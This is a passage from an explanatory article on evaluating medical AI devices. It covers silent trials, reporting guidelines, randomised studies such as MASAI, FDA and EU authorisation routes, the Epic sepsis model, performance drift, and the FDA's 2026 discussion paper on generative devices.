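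The second trial was essential because the team had used the first to find the fault, so the first was no longer a fair test. The second was still too small for some purposes, such as estimating sensitivity in girls. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. But only six scans in that trial showed a blocked kidney in a girl, and the Wilson interval for six out of six is 61% to 100%.

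Silent trials can check more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, proposes that investigators also record delays, missing data and how often the model is run on kinds of patients it was not built for. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals use silent trials too little and too narrowly. They suggest also using them to choose thresholds, test fairness among the hospital's own patients and involve those patients in the evaluation. Their international group, CANAIRI, is preparing guidance. The Toronto team had surveyed families and found that the families knew little about how the model would be used in their children's care. This finding influenced the design of the model's screen.

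*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that first ran silently in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with its output hidden from radiologists and clinicians. The evaluators used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the safety case that NHS rules require.

The researchers reviewed the output afterwards and anonymised all the data. Anonymisation protects privacy, but it could make patients hard to trace in a silent trial of the pneumothorax tool. If a researcher opens the hidden results a week later and finds a collapsed lung that no radiologist reported, somebody has to contact that patient. The plan for a silent trial should therefore specify who checks disagreements between the tool and the radiologists, how soon, and how they can trace the patient.

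Silent running also lets investigators compare a device's predictions with outcomes that the predictions haven't influenced, because clinicians don't see the output. This comparison is harder once clinicians use the device. If they act on a correct warning that a patient will deteriorate, they may prevent the deterioration, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

For the same reason, a silent trial can't show whether an alert changes anything, but it can show whether there is room for improvement. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters. For the pneumothorax tool, this could be the time between the hidden alert and the radiologist's reading. A visible alert might help if that gap is typically 40 minutes, but a gap of four minutes leaves so little room for improvement that the hospital can avoid the expense of a trial.

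### Permission to test on patients

In the next step, clinicians see the output of a possibly unauthorised device while treating patients, which the law restricts. Under the FDA's investigational device rules in the United States, if a device could seriously harm the people in the study, the sponsor needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board (the American term for a research ethics committee). If the risk is lower, the sponsor needs only the board's approval, but still has duties such as obtaining consent, monitoring the study and labelling the device as investigational. Some non-invasive diagnostic devices are exempt from most of these rules if clinicians confirm the diagnosis by an established method.

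The maker of the pneumothorax tool could argue for the exemption, because a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. A company testing software that reports normal X-rays by itself would have a much weaker argument.

Silent running is usually easier to get approved. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, American studies of this kind typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the board must still determine whether the software is a medical device. In the NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, local governance teams were able to approve the work as a service evaluation because the output was hidden.

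In the European Union, a company that wants to test an unauthorised device on patients to obtain a CE mark must apply to the member state where the clinical investigation will take place. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and participants give informed consent. For non-invasive devices outside the highest risk class, the investigation can generally start once the member state has confirmed that the application is complete, unless the ethics committee objects or national law is stricter. For riskier devices, the company must wait until the member state authorises the study. Different, generally lighter rules apply when investigators study a product that already has a CE mark within its intended use.

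Reviewers who permit a study have found its risks acceptable for learning whether the device works, so their permission is not evidence that it does.

### Level 7: clinicians see the output

Google's eye-screening tool is the best-known example of a system that had problems at this stage. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and it had performed as well as specialists on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on observations of the tool in use at 11 clinics in Thailand and interviews with the nurses who took the photographs.

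In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Some clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs in which they could see the retina well enough themselves. Under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Clinics also had to send the images over slow internet connections, and a two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of people screened that day from about 200 to 100.

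Silent running at the same clinics would probably have revealed the poor images and slow uploads, but it would not have revealed nurses steering patients away, because they were responding to the consequences of a result. Level 7 can reveal this kind of failure.

Later evidence for the tool was more encouraging. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91% of the patients whose sight was at risk, while retina specialists checking the same photographs found 85%. Both had a specificity of about 95%. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* attributes the tool to Google's sister company Verily and lists prospective interventional studies as the highest level of published evidence for it. The 2022 study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether fewer people went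 blind.

For the pneumothorax tool, a small supervised study might begin with a few radiologists on weekday shifts and a supervisor who can switch the alerts off. The investigators would record where the alert appears on the screen, whether anyone notices it, and what it interrupts. With the figures used so far, about three in four alerts would be false. Radiologists might look at every alert in the first week and hardly any by the sixth, so a one-week pilot could give a much too favourable impression.

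Over-reliance is harder to study. A radiologist may relax when the tool has not flagged an X-ray, and then overlook a collapsed lung that the tool has also missed. A pilot with 1,000 X-rays would include about 20 collapsed lungs, and a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss about two of them. Two cases are too few to learn much about a radiologist's habits, and collecting 50 would take about 25,000 X-rays. Investigators can get an answer sooner by planting known errors among stored X-rays and asking radiologists to read them under realistic time pressure, although radiologists who know they are in an experiment may be more careful.

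### The DECIDE-AI guideline

DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for early live studies of AI that supports clinical decisions. It came out of a consensus process that involved 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises its focus as clinical utility, safety, human factors (how people use the system and how its design affects their work) and preparation for larger trials.

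The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any clinical study. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces it. A report should describe the condition, the current standard practice, the intended patients and users, and where the system fits into the patients' care. It should also state which version the clinicians used, what training they had, how often they followed the output, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study.

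The item about changes is there because a team running a pilot will often move a button or adjust a threshold when users complain, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of note-taking software, lists such changes among the features that DECIDE-AI was designed for. If the maker of the X-ray tool raises the threshold in week three, readers need separate results from before and after the change, because they concern two different tools.

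Two related guidelines cover larger trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI applies to the trial protocol and CONSORT-AI to the report of results. The review advises researchers to start recording how clinicians examine, override or act on a model's recommendations early, before the model's accuracy is settled.

Like TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI covers reporting and sets no pass mark. More consistent reporting would still help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently.

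There are also few studies from the later stages. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for research on evaluating and monitoring clinical AI after development, and included only 18 studies or reports. Some were silent evaluations or concerned governance. The direct evidence from live use came mostly from richer countries and leaned towards radiology. The review excluded documents from companies and regulators, so it may have missed much work on commercial products.

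### Level 8: comparison with ordinary care

A pilot can show that radiologists like the alerts and open flagged X-rays quickly, but not that the alerts made them faster. Something else could explain the speed, such as the department hiring another radiologist in the same month. Level 8 requires a comparison between using the tool and working without it, preferably with the tool assigned at random.

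Suppose that 60% of patients with a collapsed lung who need treatment currently get it within two hours, and the maker hopes to raise this to 70%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 353 patients per group, or 706 altogether. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung and every one needs treatment, the trial has to cover about 35,300 X-rays, which is three and a half years' work for a department that takes 10,000 a year. Since many small collapses need no treatment, the true number would be higher.

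The formula also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, which is doubtful here. Moving a flagged X-ray to the front of the queue pushes the others back, including those from the comparison group. The investigators could avoid this by switching the tool on and off for whole weeks or by randomising whole hospitals, but either design usually requires even more patients.

#### Better decisions in Nairobi

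Trials can measure clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes, and better performance does not guarantee better outcomes. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, a language-model assistant that checks the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the assistant over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi.

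Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. The assistant may still have helped patients, since most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway and a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The study supports a claim about clinicians' errors, but a claim about patients' health would need further evidence.

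The result also depended on Penda coaching its clinicians, who initially ignored many of the serious warnings, and following up on how they used the tool. Another chain that installed the same assistant without this support might see much less benefit. OpenAI supplied the underlying model and helped run the study, which is a good reason to repeat it independently.

#### Breast screening in Sweden

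The MASAI trial is among the strongest tests of any AI medical device so far. Between 2021 and 2022, investigators randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

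Earlier reports from the trial showed that the software cut the number of readings by 44%, and that screening detected 338 cancers in the group that used it and 262 in the other group. These figures were not enough to judge whether the change was safe, because they did not include the cancers each method had missed. The investigators therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

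Gommers and colleagues published that count in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance that AI would count as "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if any increase was less than 20%. The result meets that test because the upper limit of the interval is 18%. It makes a reduction in interval cancers plausible but does not establish one.

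Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. Results from later screening rounds are needed to estimate how many cancers fall into each group, and the trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

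Even with those gaps, a hospital that screens the same way has good evidence that it can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers. The software already had a CE mark when the trial began, so in this case authorisation came well before level 8.

#### Lay users and chatbots

A randomised study is not automatically at level 8. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home.

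When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group. Participants often left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they did not always include it in their answer.

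Nobody in the study was ill, so it does not measure patient outcomes. People with real chest pain might also describe it more fully than people reading about someone else's. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. A higher exam score would not establish that, so a company that wants to sell a chatbot to the public has to test it with members of the public.

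### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Regulators face the same problem with generative devices, whose users can type anything and may get a different answer each time. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance, changes no policy, and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

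Few such devices have reached the American market, if any. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorised one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that converses through a language model but follows a fixed protocol underneath. Whether that is an exception depends on what counts as a generative device. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, so it has an interest in how the rules turn out.)

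#### A grid for risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for future heart disease
- information that does, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
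- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. A system that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than one that ordered clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, because a mistake with the second could kill the patient.

A company can't lower its position by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA is also considering whether the same output carries more risk when it goes to a patient, who may be unable to check it, than to a professional. Conversations are harder to classify because a chatbot may start with general information and end by telling someone what to do.

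The paper does not cover the pneumothorax tool because the tool is not generative. On the paper's scale, the tool would count as providing information to a radiologist, while software that reports normal X-rays by itself would be at the autonomous end.

#### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering an approach it calls competency-based for generative devices, because the range of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively. The approach is similar to how medical schools test students' knowledge, supervise their practice and then keep checking them, since no school can examine a student on every patient the student will ever meet.

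The first part would be benchmarking, with standard, reusable tests done without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in the paper, covering safety, clinical proficiency, performance under varied conditions and, for devices that carry out tasks by themselves, safe planning and use of tools. Some tests penalise a device both for reassuring someone who needs an ambulance and for sending everyone to the emergency department, which also does harm. Others repeat a question in different words, or use prompts meant to push the device beyond its intended use.

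The company would have to test the finished product, including its instructions to the model, its safeguards and its screen. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that benchmark results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to establish that a device built on it is competent. A company therefore could not rely on a language model's score on a medical licensing exam.

The second part, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. The clinical levels in the table are included for comparison and do not come from the FDA's paper.

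| Form of confirmation | What happens | Nearest clinical level |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored information from real patients | 4 or 5, depending on where the data came from |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live workflow with its output hidden | 6 |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | None |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | 5 to 7, depending on whether the cases are live and who sees the output |
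| Prospective study | Investigators follow new patients under a plan, sometimes with randomisation | 7, or 8 if they compare outcomes with and without the device |

Fleuren and colleagues wrote the clinical scale with prediction models in mind, and it doesn't include tests with actors playing patients, but such tests fill a gap for chatbots. A hospital can keep an X-ray alert hidden and still learn whether it was right, but it can't fully hide a chatbot's replies, because what the patient types next depends on them. Actors can hold the whole conversation without putting a patient at risk. Because they know their parts, however, they may mention symptoms that a confused or frightened person would leave out, so a good result with actors would still need confirmation with ordinary users.

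A prospective study would not always be necessary. The FDA suggests matching the form of confirmation to the device's risk and intended use, and it asks whether monitoring after sale could make up for some of the uncertainty that remains before sale. Under this approach, a low-risk device could reach the market at level 6, with evidence from silent running, or at level 5, with evidence from stored data alone.

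#### What the paper leaves unsettled

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. A company can therefore place its product roughly on the grid without knowing whether the product needs a trial.

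According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is also asking whether to judge some devices against the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This could be fair to a tool for a clinic with no radiologist, but a device that is better than no care could still be worse than an ordinary doctor, so its label would have to make the comparison clear. The agency also suggests that some devices should be tested together with the clinicians who use them. The Oxford results support doing the same with patients, since the chatbots' performance alone poorly predicted how well people did with their help.

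The agency had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers the five forms of confirmation reasonable and notes that they have been used for other kinds of device. Her main objection is that the FDA's paper discusses how to test a device but not how a company should decide what counts as passing when the device's answers vary and the device may keep changing. A company with a chatbot has to define a wrong answer before it can set a passing threshold, whereas the maker of the pneumothorax tool can set a minimum sensitivity before a trial begins.

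## What authorisation and routine use add

Most AI medical devices go on sale without evidence comparable to the MASAI trial. Authorisation lets a hospital buy a device for its intended use and means someone outside the company has looked at the evidence. The amount of evidence depends on which authorisation route the maker took.

### Three American routes

Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process. The American Hospital Association puts the share at more than 96%, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective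 as the predicate.

The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA decides which tests and other controls the device needs, and later products can use the device as their predicate. In 2018 the agency authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which flags suspected strokes on brain scans. That decision created a category for software that brings urgent images to a specialist's attention. In 2019 the FDA cleared two products in this category, from Zebra Medical Vision and GE Healthcare, that flag pneumothorax.

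The public summary for Zebra's product gives sensitivity and specificity of about 93% each on 588 archived X-rays. In an emergency department where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, about 21% of its alerts would be right. The evidence in the summary is roughly what the invented pneumothorax tool has at level 5. Neither product needed evidence that patients were treated sooner, and a later tool that uses one of them as its predicate may not need it either.

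Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to the highest-risk devices, such as many implants. The company must provide evidence about its own device, usually including clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. Few AI devices have taken this route.

Buyers may also see the phrase "breakthrough device". This designation gives a company faster and closer contact with the FDA during development, but it does not permit the company to sell the device. MedTech Dive reported after the August 2026 discussion paper that the FDA had given the designation to a handful of generative tools, including two features that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports.

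### European conformity assessment

Under European law, which has no predicate route, the maker must show that its product meets the general safety and performance requirements of the 2017 regulation. The product's risk class determines who checks this. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher. The pneumothorax tool would probably be in Class IIb, because a wrong decision about a collapsed lung could seriously harm the patient.

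A notified body then audits the maker's quality system and examines its technical documentation. This includes a clinical evaluation, in which the maker uses published research, its own tests and sometimes data on similar devices to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. The regulation normally requires clinical investigations for Class III and implantable devices, but the maker of a Class IIb X-ray tool may be able to justify relying on archived images.

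European buyers can see less of this evidence than American ones. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices, so a hospital that wants to see the clinical evaluation for the X-ray tool has to ask the maker.

Authorisation adds legal duties that no readiness level includes. The company behind an authorised device must control its versions, investigate complaints, report serious incidents and correct or withdraw a faulty product. A university prototype at level 6 may have better evidence of accuracy but no company with these duties.

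### Outcome studies are rare

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

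These figures probably undercount the research. A search that links products to registered trials will miss studies that are in another registry or do not name the product. It also seems to miss much of the published work on accuracy. In a 2025 survey of 173 AI products for radiology with a CE mark, Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. The two markets differ, but not by enough to explain a gap between 66% and 1%. But even if Lunde missed nine out of ten outcome studies, only about 30 devices would have one.

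Weak testing before sale may lead to recalls soon afterwards. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. This association does not show that missing validation caused the recalls, and a recall can be anything from a software patch to a withdrawal.

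### What the public summaries contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the case for each device it authorises. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, checked the summaries from 2021 to 2025 against FUTURE-AI, an international guideline with six principles for trustworthy medical AI. They retrieved 1,105 summaries and set aside 586 in which they found no relevant evidence. None of the remaining 519 had evidence for all six principles, and on closer reading 128 (25%) had no evidence for any of them.

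The headline figure of 25% therefore excludes most of the summaries with nothing to report. If the 586 really contained no evidence, 714 of the 1,105 (65%) had none. The last column of the table shows the figure for each principle after the same adjustment.

| Principle | Summaries with some evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 58% | 27% |
| Universality | 174 | 34% | 16% |
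| Usability | 136 | 26% | 12% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25% | 12% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8% | 4% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3% | 2% |

A summary needed only to compare results between men and women to count as evidence on fairness, and only to report a test at several institutions to count as evidence on universality. Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%. Summaries that covered three or more principles became no more common.

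The search method may have made the gaps look larger than they are. Software first scanned the summaries for words such as "fairness", "robustness" and "bias", but not for "subgroup" or "external", which companies would be likely to use when describing this evidence. Salih and colleagues reduced the problem by also reading the summaries that contained none of their keywords, though some evidence could still have been missed. An earlier review that they cite looked for plain facts rather than keywords, and also found large gaps. Of 692 FDA-authorised devices, 3.6% had summaries that reported the race or ethnicity of patients in the validation data, and 82% had summaries that did not give patients' ages.

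### Two replies to the critics

The FDA sees far more than it publishes. A company's submission can run to thousands of pages, much of it confidential, so a test missing from the public summary may still have been done. Salih and colleagues accept this and describe their results as a measure of public reporting, not of the devices. The possibility of unpublished tests is a good defence of the regulator, but it does little to help a hospital, which can't compare its own patients with test data it has never seen.

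The other reply is that many devices don't need an outcome trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, a job technicians otherwise do by hand, should be judged on whether its measurements agree with those of experts across the range of patients and scanners. A trial of whether patients live longer would cost millions and would mostly test how cardiologists use the measurements. A large share of authorised AI devices do similar work, such as measuring, outlining or cleaning up images, so the figure of three in 1,357 doesn't mean that the other 1,354 lack evidence they should have.

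This reply fully covers the claim "measures volume to within 5% of an expert", but not "reduces heart failure admissions", even for the same software. It partly covers the pneumothorax tool. Archived X-rays can show how accurate the tool is, but a maker that advertises faster treatment needs a study that measured time to treatment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Wide use may not be a substitute for such studies, because even hundreds of hospitals might not notice that a product doesn't work. The best-known reason for this doubt is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scored each inpatient's risk of it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before anyone published a large independent test.

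*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. It reported an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). About one alert in eight would have been for a patient who developed sepsis. Epic replied that the study had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.

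Tarabichi and colleagues later randomly assigned 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department so that staff saw the model's alerts for some and not for others. With the alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors, the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. A model with mediocre accuracy can evidently help when somebody is ready to act on its alerts. This is level 8 evidence, but only for one emergency department and one way of handling the alerts, so it would not justify the same claim about a surgical ward in Michigan.

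In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Another Michigan study, published by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, helps explain why the original model had looked better than it was. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried.

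Epic's original model had reached hospitals without FDA authorisation. In guidance issued in 2022, the FDA listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. In 2024, the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a different company's AI test for sepsis, through the De Novo route.

Routine use can provide evidence about rare failures that few companies could afford to collect before sale. By the rule of three, if a device processed 300,000 X-rays without a crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its crash rate would be about one in 100,000. But this evidence exists only if someone keeps records, and a claim such as "used in 400 hospitals" only describes sales.

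### Drift

A device can also get worse without being modified. Drift is a change in performance after release caused by changes in patients, equipment, clinical practice or the model itself. When COVID-19 patients filled American hospitals in spring 2020, many had the fevers and fast breathing that Epic's sepsis model associated with sepsis. Wong and colleagues found in a separate study of 24 hospitals that the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts that April.

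A fall in sensitivity is harder to notice than a sudden jump in alerts. In the emergency department with 200 collapsed lungs a year, the pneumothorax tool raises about 56 alerts a month, true and false together. If a new scanner causes the specificity to fall from 95% to 90%, the monthly number rises to about 97, and the radiologists will complain within weeks. If the sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number drops only to 54, a change nobody would see on a chart.

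To detect the lost sensitivity, the hospital has to check the tool against the radiologists' final reports and count the collapsed lungs it failed to flag. The number of collapsed lungs it needs is roughly

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, with the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as in the trial calculation. For a fall from 90% to 80% the answer is about 85, which is five months' worth of cases. Meanwhile the tool misses twice as many patients as it should.

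A maker that pools the results of 20 such hospitals would have 85 cases in about eight days. But pooling hides problems at individual hospitals. If sensitivity falls to 60% at one hospital and stays at 90% at the other 19, the average is still 88.5%. Good monitoring of this tool therefore needs both the maker's volume of data and each hospital's knowledge of its own scanners, and it depends heavily on the maker and hospitals agreeing who does what.

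### Planned updates

Companies usually correct drift by updating the model, but a substantial change to an authorised device can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, provided the new version passes the agreed tests.

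For the pneumothorax tool, such a plan might allow retraining on images from new portable scanners. It could require the new version to reach 90% sensitivity on X-rays not used in training, with no loss of specificity on the older scanners. It could also require the maker to tell every hospital before the switch. Extending the tool to children would fall outside the plan because it changes the intended use. The FDA began accepting these plans in 2020, as Covington notes, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

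A plan works less well for changes the device maker does not control. A device built on another firm's language model may behave differently after that firm updates the model. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. A device maker could, for example, insist on keeping a fixed version of the model until it has rerun its own tests.

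An update can be lawful when released and still have less evidence behind it than the version it replaces. Under Lavin and colleagues' scale, a changed product returns to an earlier level. The clinical scale has no rule for updates, but a sensible one is to give the new version whatever level is supported by the evidence that still applies to it. Suppose the pneumothorax tool had reached level 8 before each of these changes.

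| Change | Evidence that still applies | Level until someone repeats the later tests |
|---|---|---|
| The maker corrects a spelling mistake in the manual | All of it | 8 |
| Alerts move from the reading screen to a phone | Accuracy and silent running, but not how radiologists respond | 6 |
| The maker raises the alert threshold | The stored scores from silent running, which investigators can recount at the new threshold | 6 |
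| The maker retrains the model | None of the old accuracy results | 4 or 5, depending on where the new test images came from |

Companies are unlikely to repeat a trial on 35,300 X-rays each time they retrain a model, and requiring them to do so could discourage useful updates. If the new version does at least as well in silent running and radiologists use it in the same way, the old trial is still good reason to expect a benefit. But this is an inference from an earlier version, so the maker should say which version the trial tested.

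### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

If monitoring worked well, regulators could perhaps ask for less evidence before sale. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA says it is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks "through greater reliance on postmarket monitoring". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of monitoring the paper discusses: repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for signs of declining performance.

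Innolitics asked for this trade before the paper came out and calls the sentence the most important in the paper. It argues that studies before sale and monitoring after it both control the same risk, so a regulator can use more of one and less of the other. This argument has some merit. A test on 300 collapsed lungs at three hospitals will miss problems that a year of use at 50 hospitals would expose, and the difference is greater for a chatbot, which has unlimited possible inputs.

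Monitoring usually has no comparison group, so it can track a tool's accuracy but not its effect on patients. The first patients also bear the risk while the data accumulate. Lenz points out a gap in the existing rules, which require companies to verify a released device again when they change its design, although drift can happen without such a change.

Older FDA guidance on new and high-risk devices allowed a similar arrangement, in which data collected after sale could settle remaining questions about effectiveness. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

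#### Who would do the monitoring

The American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where necessary, could streamline clearance, according to 24x7. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the association also warned that current rules do not fully deal with drift and that the forms for reporting adverse events have no fields specific to AI. A radiologist who overlooks a collapsed lung after the tool failed to flag it may never think to report the tool, so if the FDA relies on reports of harm to learn of problems, it will miss many of them.

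The National Health Council, whose core members are patient organisations, accepts faster routes to market only with strong monitoring afterwards. In late 2025, the FDA asked how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. MedTech Dive reported that device makers told the agency to rely on its existing rules and match any monitoring to the risk, while patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would tempt companies to design products that fall just within the easier category.

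These positions leave it unclear who should monitor a device after sale. Companies want lighter requirements before sale and few new ones after it, which is not the trade the FDA described. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors and hospitals want makers held responsible for generative devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But makers don't know when a hospital has bought a new scanner. The trade body CTA told the FDA that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative tools in healthcare, or how. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

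Accepting less evidence in exchange for monitoring is therefore easiest to justify for low-risk devices whose errors show up quickly and whose makers already receive performance data from hospitals. For a tool whose main danger is a missed diagnosis, a regulator would at least want to see the monitoring running before accepting less evidence.

#### The TEMPO pilot

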